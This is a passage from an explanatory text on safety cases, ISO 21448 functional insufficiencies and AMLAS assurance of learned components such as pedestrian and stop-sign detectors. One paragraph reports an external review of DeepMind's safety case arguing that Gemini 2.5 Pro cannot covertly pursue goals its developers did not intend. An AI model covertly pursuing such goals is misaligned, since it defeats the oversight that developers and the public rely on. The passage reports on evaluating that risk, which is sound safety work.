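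The aim is an indefeasible argument. Bloomfield and Rushby take the term from epistemology, the philosophy of knowledge. They call an argument indefeasible when people have considered all credible objections thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining objection could change the decision. Some doubts may remain if the developer has identified them and is confident that they would not change the decision. Developers and assessors can stop work at this point.

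This rule is stricter than stopping when the reviewers have no more questions, but it still depends on the reviewers. The experts who reviewed Mars Polar Lander identified the right danger but accepted a wrong description of the software, and they might well have called their argument indefeasible. If they had written down the defeater and the evidence against it, someone else would at least have had a specific statement to check.

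Bloomfield and Rushby designed the method mainly for conventional systems, whose developers understand almost completely how they work. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, likewise say that classical safety cases assume precise specifications and predictable components. The carmaker does not have a near-complete understanding of its pedestrian detector, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, consider it infeasible at present to get one for learned components. They would rather trust such components as little as possible and surround them with simpler systems that monitor them.

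### Can one number express confidence in an argument?

The strength of an argument affects how much risk remains. Bloomfield and Rushby return to the subject in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), where they give this formula:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the probability that the argument is correct, R₁ is the risk if it is, and R₂ is the risk without the argument. As an invented example, suppose a carmaker argues that its brake will cause a fatal accident at most once in a million hours, but the rate could be once in a hundred hours if the argument is wrong. If the carmaker is 99% confident in the argument, the overall risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one fatal accident in 10,000 hours. That is about a hundred times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the argument is wrong.

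Many researchers have therefore tried to calculate P. Assessors assign a confidence to each piece of evidence, and a formula combines these figures step by step up to the top claim. Graydon and Holloway, two NASA researchers, examined 12 such techniques. Only two had been assessed empirically. For the others, proponents usually presented an example in which the calculation gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway then altered the examples, mostly by changing a few inputs, and found counterexamples for nine techniques.

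In one counterexample, the top claim was that a system is safe, and the argument relied on a list of hazards. With 99.9% confidence that the list was complete, the technique gave 89.996% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence in the list to 0.01%, meaning that it was almost certainly incomplete, the technique still gave 86.404% confidence in safety.

Another counterexample applies to methods that average the confidence in the lower claims. Two claims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If the developer splits the stronger claim into ten claims and assigns 95% to each, the average rises to 90.9%, although the evidence about the system has not changed.

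Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should check an argument's logic before they calculate anything. An argument whose hazard list is almost certainly wrong would fail this check and never reach the calculation. Their new method also multiplies the combined confidence in the lower claims by the confidence in the list. If these are 90% and 85%, confidence in the top claim is 76.5%. They call the splitting example contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign should earn less confidence than the whole campaign. This reply is reasonable for tests, but it works only if assessors actually lower their figures.

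Bloomfield and Rushby previously calculated confidence in the top claim by multiplying the confidence in all the lower claims or, more cautiously, by adding up the doubts. With 20 independent claims at 95% confidence each, multiplication gives about 36% and adding the doubts gives zero. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use because confidence in the top claim always comes out very low.

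Bloomfield and Rushby's new method avoids the known counterexamples, but Graydon and Holloway wanted controlled experiments or historical studies before anyone used such numbers to help decide whether a critical system may enter service. Bloomfield and Rushby now give the numbers a smaller role, using them to compare arguments and decide where more effort is worthwhile. They base the main judgement on logic and the search for defeaters. *CLARISSA Confidence Measures*, a set of slides on a software tool for Assurance 2.0, rules out using the calculated doubt for overall decisions. This leaves less to dispute than in 2016, but few practitioners in the surveys and interviews that Bloomfield and Rushby cite liked quantitative methods, and some doubted that an assessment could be "reduced to a number".

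### The Nimrod and the problem of paper safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod had a recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have found the danger. The people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and the work became a paperwork exercise.

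Engineers call the result "paper safety". The Nimrod's long service was evidence only about faults that would have appeared by then. Relying on it was like trusting a word processor because nobody has reported a problem, but with much more at stake. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep and reform safety cases, and he proposed renaming them "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

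Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects more generally that people whose task is to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias can affect careful and honest developers too. She recommends that analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, accepts much of the criticism. He lists confirmation bias, arguments written after the design is finished, and paperwork exercises as weaknesses of current practice. He expects better working methods to help more than new notations or tools, and his own method has developers look for ways the system may be unsafe. The search for defeaters in Assurance 2.0 has a similar purpose. Neither approach removes confirmation bias completely, because developers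 who choose their own objections may choose the ones they can answer.

Developers may also write down serious objections and then leave them unresolved. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its language model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. The company listed several objections, known as defeaters, and called them important, but said that its case would hold in the near future. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) assumed from this that the company had accepted the remaining risks. They found that it had neither quantified those risks nor explained why they were acceptable. They could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or written it as research, and the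 omission would matter much more in a deployment decision.

Bloomfield helped to create Assurance 2.0, the method that the reviewers applied, but readers can agree with them on this point without accepting the method. Feakins and colleagues describe what established safety practice would require. Developers start the safety case when they start developing the system and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify the hazards, eliminate those they can, and make the others less likely or less severe. They record what they did about each risk that remains, and a "risk owner", the person or organisation responsible for it, decides whether to accept the risk or spend more on reducing it.

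Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for the most capable AI models mostly begin after development, with tests for dangerous behaviour. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe to use because of engineering decisions throughout their design. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are only one part of the safety argument.

### Do safety cases make systems safer?

Hardly anyone has tested under controlled conditions how well safety cases work. Their widespread use shows only that regulators and companies find them acceptable, though papers that propose safety cases for AI often cite their use in nuclear power and aviation as a reason to adopt them.

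Accident statistics would be hard to interpret even if someone collected them for this purpose. When Britain introduced safety cases, it also required operators to assess their risks, adopt a safety management plan and commission independent audits. If accidents then declined, any of these measures could have been the cause. Serious accidents are also so rare in most of these industries that a comparison would take many years.

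Commercial aviation has one of the best safety records of any industry, and its software developers follow DO-178C, a prescriptive standard. This record gives regulators little reason to require explicit safety arguments, at least for familiar kinds of software. It doesn't show that such arguments are unnecessary elsewhere, because prescribed requirements that work for flight control software may not work for a robot that steers around people.

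An experiment could test whether an explicit argument helps assessors notice flaws. Researchers could plant known flaws in the documents for several systems, give some assessors a safety case and others the same evidence without an argument, and count how many flaws each group found. This would not show whether safety cases prevent accidents.

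## What is a functional insufficiency, and how does it differ from a fault?

In a hypothetical case, SMIRK's detector gives a pedestrian a score of 0.40 and the car drives on, although nothing in it is broken. The standard ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind under the term "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It defines a functional insufficiency as either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency (ISO, 2022).

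### Gaps in the specification and limits of performance

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, "possibly incomplete", that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance on the road activates it. ISO's examples include a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its designers specified the gap incompletely, and a system that can't handle an unusual road sign because the specification omitted it. A performance insufficiency is an equipment limit, such as a sensor's short range or a processor's low speed, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in the same way.

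Insufficiencies of specification and of performance can each affect the whole vehicle or one element of it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples from braking. If a designer specifies too little braking for some situation, the vehicle-level specification is insufficient. If the designer specifies a detection range too short for the roads where the car will drive, the object detector's specification is insufficient. A detector that finds too few obstacles has a performance insufficiency.

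ISO uses "intended" in a weaker sense than ordinary speech does. It defines the intended functionality as the specified functionality, and the intended behaviour as what the developer considers normal given the limits of the technology. SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss a certain share of pedestrians, so a miss is arguably part of its intended behaviour.

A shortcoming counts as a functional insufficiency only if it can contribute to hazardous behaviour or keep the system from dealing with foreseeable misuse. Until someone has established that, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) objects that this is circular, because the standard explains hazardous behaviour in terms of functional insufficiencies and defines those in terms of hazardous behaviour. The objection is correct, so an analyst can't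 tell from the definitions alone whether a brief, gentle ghost braking is hazardous. The developer has to settle that separately, for instance by limiting how hard and how long a car may brake for no reason. ISO allows for such physical limits in the acceptance criterion.

### From an insufficiency to an injury

ISO splits the path to an accident into steps. For SMIRK's missed pedestrian they are:

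1. Functional insufficiency: the detector gives low scores to people whose clothes differ from those in its training images.
2. Triggering condition: someone in such clothes steps onto the road.
3. Output insufficiency: the detector reports no pedestrian.
4. Hazardous behaviour: the car does not brake, which creates the hazard of hitting someone.
5. Hazardous event: the car fails to brake while the person is in its path.
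6. Harm: the car hits the person, because neither the driver nor the pedestrian reacts in time.

An insufficiency can stay dormant for years. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) gives the example of a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. The system works as intended until the car approaches a slower vehicle on a curve and the radar detects that vehicle late.

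ISO gives an example of ghost braking, in which a car's emergency braking system misidentifies a road sign on a highway as a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the insufficiency is the system's inaccurate perception. The braking injures someone only in certain circumstances, such as when another car is close behind.

ISO calls an insufficiency single-point if it can cause hazardous behaviour by itself. When SMIRK's detector misses a person, the car does not brake, whatever the radar registers. A multiple-point insufficiency causes hazardous behaviour only in combination with others. SMIRK brakes on an empty road only if the radar registers an object that isn't there and the detector detects a pedestrian in the same place.

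Czarnecki and Kuwajima think the chain is too coarse for learned functions because it leaves out time. If the detector misses the obstacle in one image, the car can make up for it by braking harder afterwards. At 70 km/h, a car with SMIRK's camera travels about two metres between images, so one miss delays braking by about that distance. Twenty misses in a row delay it by 39 metres, half the distance at which the brake should have started to act. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore propose describing dangerous errors as patterns, such as the total time during an approach in which the detector misses the obstacle. A developer can then limit how often that pattern may occur, which reflects the danger better than an error rate per image.

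They also sort the circumstances of an accident by what they affect. The colour of an obstacle affects the camera's image but not the injury. Road friction affects whether the car can stop but not the image, while the presence of the obstacle affects both. An analyst estimating severity can ignore colour, but has to consider it when looking for reasons the detector might fail.

ISO also counts foreseeable misuse among the causes. If a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car fails to stop at a stop sign, the misuse is itself a triggering condition. A driver who falls asleep while supervising the car does not cause the car's error, but cannot correct it. If the car has a camera that monitors the driver for inattention, an accident requires an inattentive driver and two insufficiencies, one in the driving function and one in the monitoring camera, each with its own triggering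 condition. Both conditions can have the same cause. Low sun could dazzle the front camera and also make the driver put on sunglasses, which hide the driver's eyes from the monitoring camera.

### Known and unknown scenarios

A developer can analyse only the situations that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448 therefore sorts scenarios, meaning sequences of events on the road, by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developer knows about them:

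| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to shrink areas 2 and 3. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of area 3 as the novel part of the standard. It adds that the system must remain reasonably available, since a developer could otherwise eliminate both hazardous areas by switching the function off.

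A carmaker might never have considered reflective clothing, and its brake might fail to detect people who wear it. Encounters with those people are then in area 3. When a tester discovers the problem, the encounters move to area 2, although the cars on the road are as dangerous as before. The encounters move to area 1 only when the carmaker has changed the brake and shown that it works. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (2022) describes the two moves as hazard identification and hazard mitigation.

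*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Suppose a car has ten hazardous scenarios. Nine each occur once in ten million kilometres, and the tenth occurs once in 100,000. Fixing the nine rare ones would remove 90% of the hazardous scenarios but only about 8% of the hazardous encounters.

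The developer evaluates the risk of known scenarios one by one. This is impossible for unknown scenarios, so the developer has to show by statistical testing that hazardous ones are rare enough. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but does not supply the quantities an estimate would need, such as the number of hazardous scenarios and their probabilities.

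Developers can also search for unknown scenarios in simulation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) presents a tool that turns written descriptions of awkward situations, such as a narrow passage or a blocked view, into simulated scenes. When the vehicle's navigation software breaks a safety limit in a scene, the tool flags that scene as area 3, and engineers then try to move it to area 2 and area 1. This can uncover real problems, but only ones the simulator can represent. For example, a simulator that draws reflective material like ordinary cloth would not have revealed what happened on the IIHS track.

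### How the developer works through the standard

The binding part of ISO 21448 consists of nine clauses, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). Czarnecki and Kuwajima present them as a cycle:

1. The developer specifies the function, its operating domain and its design.
2. The developer identifies the hazards, rates them and sets acceptance criteria. A hazard needs no further analysis if it can't injure anyone or if people can generally control it.
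3. The developer looks for functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions, and estimates how likely they are to lead to the hazard.
4. If the risk is too high, the developer modifies or restricts the function and goes back to the specification.
5. Otherwise the developer plans the tests, evaluates the known scenarios and then explores unknown ones. A failure at either stage also leads back to step 4.
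6. The developer reviews the evidence, argues that the residual risk is acceptable, and recommends for or against release.
7. After release the developer monitors the vehicles and feeds new problems back into the cycle.

In step 4, the developer of a brake like SMIRK's could retrain the detector, add another sensor, or restrict the function, for example by switching the brake off in the dark. This would prevent ghost braking at night, but it would not help a pedestrian whom the detector would have missed anyway. It would only make clear that the driver must not rely on the brake. Another option in the standard is to hand control back to the driver, but this is hardly feasible with four seconds to go.

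ISO calls the standard a "general argument framework". In the first version, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), only the objectives of the clauses were binding, and a developer could claim compliance by listing them and arguing that it had met each one. This is closer to a safety case than to DO-178C's list of activities, so the standard's value depends heavily on who examines the argument.

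### Why ISO 26262 did not cover this

The original ISO 26262 (ISO, 2011) excluded the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is wrong. ISO now explains that the standard assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. That assumption is reasonable for an ordinary brake, because everyone agrees that the car should slow down when the driver presses the pedal, and engineers have to make sure that it does. It is much less reasonable for SMIRK, where the instruction "brake when the score reaches 0.448" may be dangerous even if the software follows it perfectly.

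According to the *White Paper*, the need for a complementary approach emerged while ISO was revising ISO 26262 between 2016 and 2018. The 2019 version of ISO 21448 was meant mainly for driver assistance, where a human driver remains responsible. The 2022 edition extends to cars that can drive themselves anywhere. It excludes functions such as airbags and stability control, which engineers already have well-trusted methods for designing and testing.

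### Is an insufficiency a systematic fault by another name?

ISO concedes in the introduction to its 2022 standard that "one could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but maintains that they need their own measures. In the 2019 introduction, ISO did not make this concession and called the two kinds of safety "distinct and complementary". It added the concession in the 2021 draft but did not remove "distinct" until the final text of 2022, which kept only "complementary". The change may be only editorial, but it looks like a retreat from the claim that the two are different.

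There is a good case that the distinction between functional insufficiencies and faults is administrative. Defects in the specification already count as systematic faults, which would include an insufficiency of specification, and engineers were dealing with incomplete specifications long before ISO 21448. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that ISO 21448 keeps ISO 26262's definitions of risk and safety. The exemption for airbags also supports this view. An airbag can fall short of what people need just as a pedestrian detector can, but it is exempt because engineers have trusted methods for it.

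The boundary is also unclear in some cases. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) assigns most hardware, calibration and software faults to ISO 26262 and the effects of weather to ISO 21448. But when a lens cracks and moisture condenses behind the crack, both standards are relevant, and a sensor that drifts out of calibration with age may fall under either one, depending on the analysis. Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that both standards cover component insufficiencies, though ISO 26262 does not yet do so adequately for AI.

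Analysts have managed to apply the distinction, which is some evidence that it is real. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) started from 103 ways in which hazards could arise and kept 55 as potentially relevant to ISO 21448. Most of the others involved faults in control units or communication networks, which plainly belonged to ISO 26262. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a failed control unit is much easier to classify than an algorithm that runs correctly and gives a bad answer.

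A better argument for separating insufficiencies from faults is that engineers can address them differently. Under ISO 26262, developers take the specification as given, whereas under ISO 21448 they keep revising it as new weaknesses appear. *On the validation of complex systems operating in open contexts* (2019) emphasises this difference and traces insufficiencies to invalid assumptions about the world. *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection* adds that learned functions need quantitative requirements as well as the qualitative ones in ISO 26262. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) also has a practical reason to separate insufficiencies from systematic failures, because it describes a mechanism that catches the effects of insufficiencies while the car is driving.

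Every step of ISO's chain has a counterpart in the Warsaw landing, even though the landing involved an aircraft and happened long before either car standard existed. The rule for detecting that the aircraft was on the ground was an insufficiency of specification, because it wrongly assumed how a landed aircraft loads its landing gear and spins its wheels. The triggering condition was a fast touchdown on one leg of the gear in standing water. The hazardous behaviour was the delay in braking, which the pilots could not override.

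But the same rule was a systematic fault by the usual definition, because it was a defect in the specification that would have delayed braking on any similar landing. The software did not meet its designers' aim of braking promptly after touchdown, but it correctly applied the detailed conditions on weight and wheel speed. Whether an investigator calls this a fault or a functional insufficiency therefore depends on which document they start from. The remedy would also have been the ordinary one for a fault, since a programmer can write down, review and test Leyman's alternative rule. The distinction is mostly administrative in this case, though it may still have been useful, because under a standard like ISO 21448 somebody would have had to look for landings in which the rule fails.

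The pedestrian with a score of 0.40 is different because the developer can't correct that miss in isolation. Retraining the detector changes its scores on all images, so it may detect this pedestrian but miss another it used to detect. The miss can also be called a systematic fault, since the same image will get the same score in every car, but the label doesn't help the developer remove it. The developer can make such misses rarer but can't promise to eliminate them, and then has to find out how rare they are.

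There is a real difference between defects that engineers can find and remove and shortcomings that they can only make less frequent, but ISO's categories don't follow it. ISO 21448 puts the Warsaw rule and the pedestrian detector in the same category, although the rule could have been repaired like any other mistake in a specification. ISO's two kinds of insufficiency, of specification and of performance, also overlap. If a sensor has a range of 60 metres and the road requires 80, the shortfall is a limit of performance, but it is also a gap in the specification if the designers asked for only 60. If they asked for 80, the sensor has failed to meet its requirement.

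### A component that needs no integrity level

The distinction matters in practice because integrity levels come from ISO 26262. Engineers rate each malfunction by its severity (S0 to S3), how often the situation arises (E1 to E4) and how hard it is for people to control (C0 to C3). Combinations with low ratings get the label "quality management" (QM) instead of an integrity level, and ISO 26262 requires no safety measures for them beyond normal good practice.

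*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that some engineers take this label as proof that a component is harmless. It gives the counterexample of a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways, while the driver remains responsible for supervising it. A learned perception component helps determine whether the car is on a suitable road. The car is on a motorway-like road beside a real motorway, and the component mistakenly places it on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits something.

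Abbaspour and colleagues analysed this hazard under both standards. Under ISO 26262 they rated the unintended activation S2, E2 and C2, which gives QM, meaning that no integrity level is needed. They also noted that the driver is responsible for activating the function safely. Under ISO 21448 they again rated the hazard S2 and C2, but here the developer must assess the residual risk, because the screening step depends only on whether severity and controllability are both above zero, not on how often the situation arises.

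This example establishes their main point, that a QM label does not rule out a dangerous insufficiency. The point is consistent with the label's scope, since the label comes from an analysis of malfunctions, not performance. The example does not show how often the problem occurs. The abstract mentions case studies and the conclusion mentions "real-world" ones, but the paper presents only this constructed scenario and no data from vehicles in use. Abbaspour and colleagues also assume, rather than calculate, that the residual risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. All four authors work for the chipmaker Qualcomm.

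They acknowledge that the requirements they derive for the component are also illustrations. One requirement is at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. If the component classifies the road five times a second, the minimum rate they set for its confidence score, 99% accuracy would permit about 1,800 errors in ten hours, far more than the one the requirement allows.

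The mistake in their example may instead have been to expect too much of the driver. They argue that hands-off driving weakens the driver's supervision, because drivers may not know where the function is safe to use. If so, the hazard may deserve C3, "difficult to control or uncontrollable", instead of C2. In the ISO 26262 table that they reproduce, S2, E2 and C3 give integrity level A, so the existing standard would have caught the problem if the hazard had been rated C3.

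### The revision of ISO 21448

ISO is revising the standard. It marked the 2022 edition as "to be revised" on 14 October 2025, and the second edition became a working draft on 3 July 2026, according to the project record for ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The record lists the same scope as in 2022, which includes both kinds of insufficiency and excludes faults covered by ISO 26262, but such an early draft can still change a good deal. ISO's "Functional safety" working group is responsible for both this revision and the current revision of the management part of ISO 26262, so it could change the boundary between insufficiencies and faults in both standards.

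## Which principles still hold when a function is learned from data?

The five principles that Hawkins, Habli and Kelly published in 2013 do not refer to code. For a learned pedestrian detector, as for any other software, a carmaker can want requirements that address the hazards, proof that those requirements keep their intent as they are broken down and that the software meets them, a search for other hazardous behaviour, and confidence in proportion to the risk. But the usual methods of meeting the principles assume that somebody wrote the function down, first as requirements and then as code, which nobody does for a learned function.

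Hawkins and Habli later helped to develop a method for this case, called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) presents the method as a manual, and *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a journal article. SMIRK's developers used AMLAS for their safety case.

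The method has six stages, which run alongside ordinary development. Each stage comes with a GSN argument template, which the developer fills in with details of the system and references to evidence. If a problem arises at one stage, the developer may have to return to an earlier one.

| AMLAS stage | Main claim | Evidence or support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The learned component satisfies the safety requirements assigned to it, in a defined environment | Descriptions of the system, the environment and the component, plus the arguments from the later stages |
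| 2. Requirements | The requirements on the model are a valid version of those assigned to the component | Expert review, or simulation of a system that meets the requirements |
| 3. Data | The data for developing and verifying the model are sufficient | A report justifying the data requirements, and checks that the data meet them |
| 4. Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | A log of design decisions, and the developers' own test results |
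| 5. Verification | The model meets its safety requirements on data that played no part in its development | Independent test results, a justification of the test data, and sometimes a mathematical proof |
| 6. Deployment | The installed component still satisfies the requirements assigned to it | Checks of the hardware and software, integration tests, and a log of assumptions to monitor |

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a hypothetical stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. They report no real test results, but the example is detailed enough to show where the conventional methods no longer work.

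### Requirements: what counts as a pedestrian?

Principle 1 assumes that engineers can describe the dangerous outputs precisely enough to test. For an infusion pump, "One press of a key shall enter one digit" is precise enough. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose detector must, at 50 metres from a crossing, identify pedestrians who are on the crossing or close to it, in their correct position. The 50 metres are easy to test, but it is unclear how near counts as "close", or whether someone pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter or a driver stepping out of a parked car counts as a pedestrian.

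Engineers who read the requirement know its purpose and would mostly agree on the answers. The training program has only the labelled images, so the people who draw the boxes decide whether the child on the scooter counts, perhaps without realising they are making a safety decision.

In safety research, the semantic gap is the difference between what people intend and what they have managed to specify. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu et al., 2024) traces it to tasks whose objectives people can define only partly or implicitly. Someone driving from York to London fills in the details on the way, but when a machine drives, its developers have to settle them in advance or leave them to the training.

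The gap is small where engineers control the surroundings. London's driverless Docklands Light Railway, for example, has physical controls that keep people off its tracks and signals that regulate the other trains. The gap also existed before machine learning. The designers of the Airbus that crashed at Warsaw had trouble specifying "on the ground", but they ended up with a few conditions on weight and wheel speed that a reviewer could read and dispute. Reviewers cannot read SMIRK's criteria for identifying a pedestrian, which are spread over 7.5 million parameters.

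Developers can still specify how often the detector may be wrong, and in what way. At stage 1 of AMLAS they do this without reference to machine learning. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues reason as follows:

1. Decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, for instance by comparison with a careful and competent human driver.
2. Estimate how many stop signs the car will meet in 1,000 miles, which gives the permissible probability of missing any one of them.
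3. Work out in how many camera frames the car needs to detect a sign, since it gets many chances as it approaches.
4. Work out how far away the detection has to happen, from the car's top speed and its worst braking performance.

They arrive at three requirements. The component must detect any stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres. The probability of reporting a sign that doesn't exist must be below 1% in each frame. The reported position must be within 1.2 metres of the true one.

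Paterson and colleagues don't show the calculation behind these figures, and some of them look odd. At SMIRK's ten images a second, a 1% false detection rate would allow about 360 false detections of stop signs an hour. The car would be unusable unless other software ignored signs that appeared in only one or two frames. Such a filter works on isolated errors, but an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause a false detection in every frame until the car has passed it.

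The 95% figure has a similar problem. If the developer pools the frames from all signs, a detector would pass if it found nineteen of twenty signs in every frame they appear in and never found the twentieth. The same detector would fail if the figure applied to each sign separately. The phrase "any stop sign" suggests the stricter reading, but the developer has to decide before testing, because the two readings permit very different risks.

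Practical experience also suggests that this is the hard part. One team applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson and colleagues report that defining the scope and safety requirements was a significant challenge because the condition and the hospital setting are so uncertain. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to work out together what counted as unsafe treatment.

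### Decomposition: data in place of detailed requirements

Principle 2 governs the decomposition of requirements, which in conventional software continues down to individual lines of code. For a learned function, the decomposition stops earlier, and the next level down is a set of data. Developers don't write requirements for details such as the shape of a head or the width of a coat, and nobody can identify which parameters implement a particular requirement.

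At stage 2 of AMLAS, developers turn the component's requirements into something they can measure on a model. For the stop signs, Paterson and colleagues choose a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This common score combines precision, the share of reported signs that are real, with recall, the share of real signs that the detector reports. A detection counts as correct only if the reported box overlaps the true one enough, so the score also reflects how accurately the detector locates signs.

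The single score is convenient but loses information. It averages over all confidence thresholds, while the car will use only one. A detector with many misses and few false alarms can also get the same score as one with the opposite fault, although the hazards differ. Paterson and colleagues write that a single value is rarely enough to define safe performance, but they use one in their example. They do require the developer to show that a model with this score meets all three original requirements. Principle 2 depends entirely on that check here, and the same kind of check would have helped at Warsaw.

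A second requirement covers robustness. The score must hold in different amounts of rain and fog, in different light and glare, and for signs that are damaged or partly hidden. The developer then writes requirements for the data at stage 3, under four headings:

- Relevance: the images must resemble those from the car's own camera and show signs found on UK roads. In the example, the images come from Germany and from a different camera. The developer removes the irrelevant signs and argues that the cameras perform comparably.
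- Accuracy: each labelled box must contain the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. The developer trains the labellers and checks a random sample of their work.
- Balance: every road sign in the Highway Code must appear equally often. Signs warning of particular animals are too rare, so the developer merges them into one class.
- Completeness: the images must cover every viable combination of the listed conditions. Heavy rain is under-represented, so the developer adds synthetic images.

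Some of these answers change the specification. After the merger, the detector can no longer distinguish a warning about deer from one about toads. This is probably harmless, but a reviewer should treat it as a new requirement rather than a repair to the data.

Completeness is harder still. The list in the example has six conditions with three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations before anyone rules out impossible ones. With 100 kinds of sign, there are 172,800. The data can be complete only with respect to the list, and the list doesn't include stop signs held up by road workers or reflected in shop windows. Likewise, a carmaker that never thought of reflective clothing could have a "complete" set of pedestrian images in which nobody wears it.

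ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) gives data a life cycle much like that of software. Developers analyse how the data could affect safety, write requirements for the data set, design and build it, verify and validate it, and then maintain it. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which is less settled than a full international standard.

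These steps restore part of the lost traceability. An assessor can trace a hazard to a requirement on the data and then to the images themselves, but still can't trace the images to the model's behaviour. A data set specifies the right answer only for its own images. Training also involves chance, so two models trained on the same data will differ, and one may detect a pedestrian whom the other misses. In conventional software, programmers also have some freedom in how they implement a detailed requirement, but a reviewer can read the code they wrote.

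### Satisfaction: when some failures are within the requirement

Conventional developers satisfy principle 3 mainly by reviewing and testing code, often until the tests have executed every statement. A program that runs a neural network performs nearly the same multiplications and additions on every image, so one test image could execute almost all of the code, but the developer would learn almost nothing about which pedestrians the detector misses. Reviewing the program is still worthwhile because it can contain ordinary mistakes, such as confused units. But the detector's behaviour depends on the parameters, and reading them does not help a reviewer judge that behaviour.

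The claim therefore becomes a statistical one, that the detector is right on at least a given proportion of images of a certain kind. Paterson and colleagues build this claim in two stages, with different people and data for each.

At stage 4, the developers choose a type of model, train it and record their reasons in a decision log. In the example they pick YOLO, a widely used object detector, and start from parameters that another team trained for a self-driving truck. They train many candidates and discard those that fail on the internal test images. From the rest they choose one such that any candidate with fewer misses has more false alarms. The log helps an assessor challenge a choice, but it is weak evidence on its own, since a team can record sensible reasons for a choice that turns out badly.

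Stage 5 tests the model on verification images that its developers have never used, because developers who keep testing against the same images will gradually fit the model to them. The images should also be difficult. Paterson and colleagues want them gathered with "an adversarial mindset", for instance by combining fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. Difficult cases are good for finding weaknesses, but they are more common in this set than on the road, so the model's error rate on the set does not estimate its error rate in traffic. A developer who needs that estimate has to run a different test or correct for the difference.

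For some models the developer can add a mathematical proof. Paterson and colleagues describe DeepCert, a tool that represents fog as a change to the image with adjustable strength. For each image in the verification set, the tool can prove that no fog below a certain strength will change the detector's answer. In their illustrative graph, the detector falls below its required score at a fog strength of 0.5. If normal fog stays below that strength, the developer can argue that the robustness requirement is met.

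The proof is exact about the model, but it covers only the images in the set and only fog as the tool represents it. Real fog might affect a camera differently. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that such proofs do not yet scale to networks as large as those used in many industrial applications.

A learned function can satisfy principle 3 and still fail regularly. If a pump enters two digits for one key press, it violates its requirement, and somebody can look for the mistake. But if the stop-sign detector misses a sign in one frame, the miss may be among the 5% that its requirement allows. Meeting the requirement is therefore evidence of safety only to the extent that the 95% figure is justified.

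### Hazardous behaviour: errors that nobody can list

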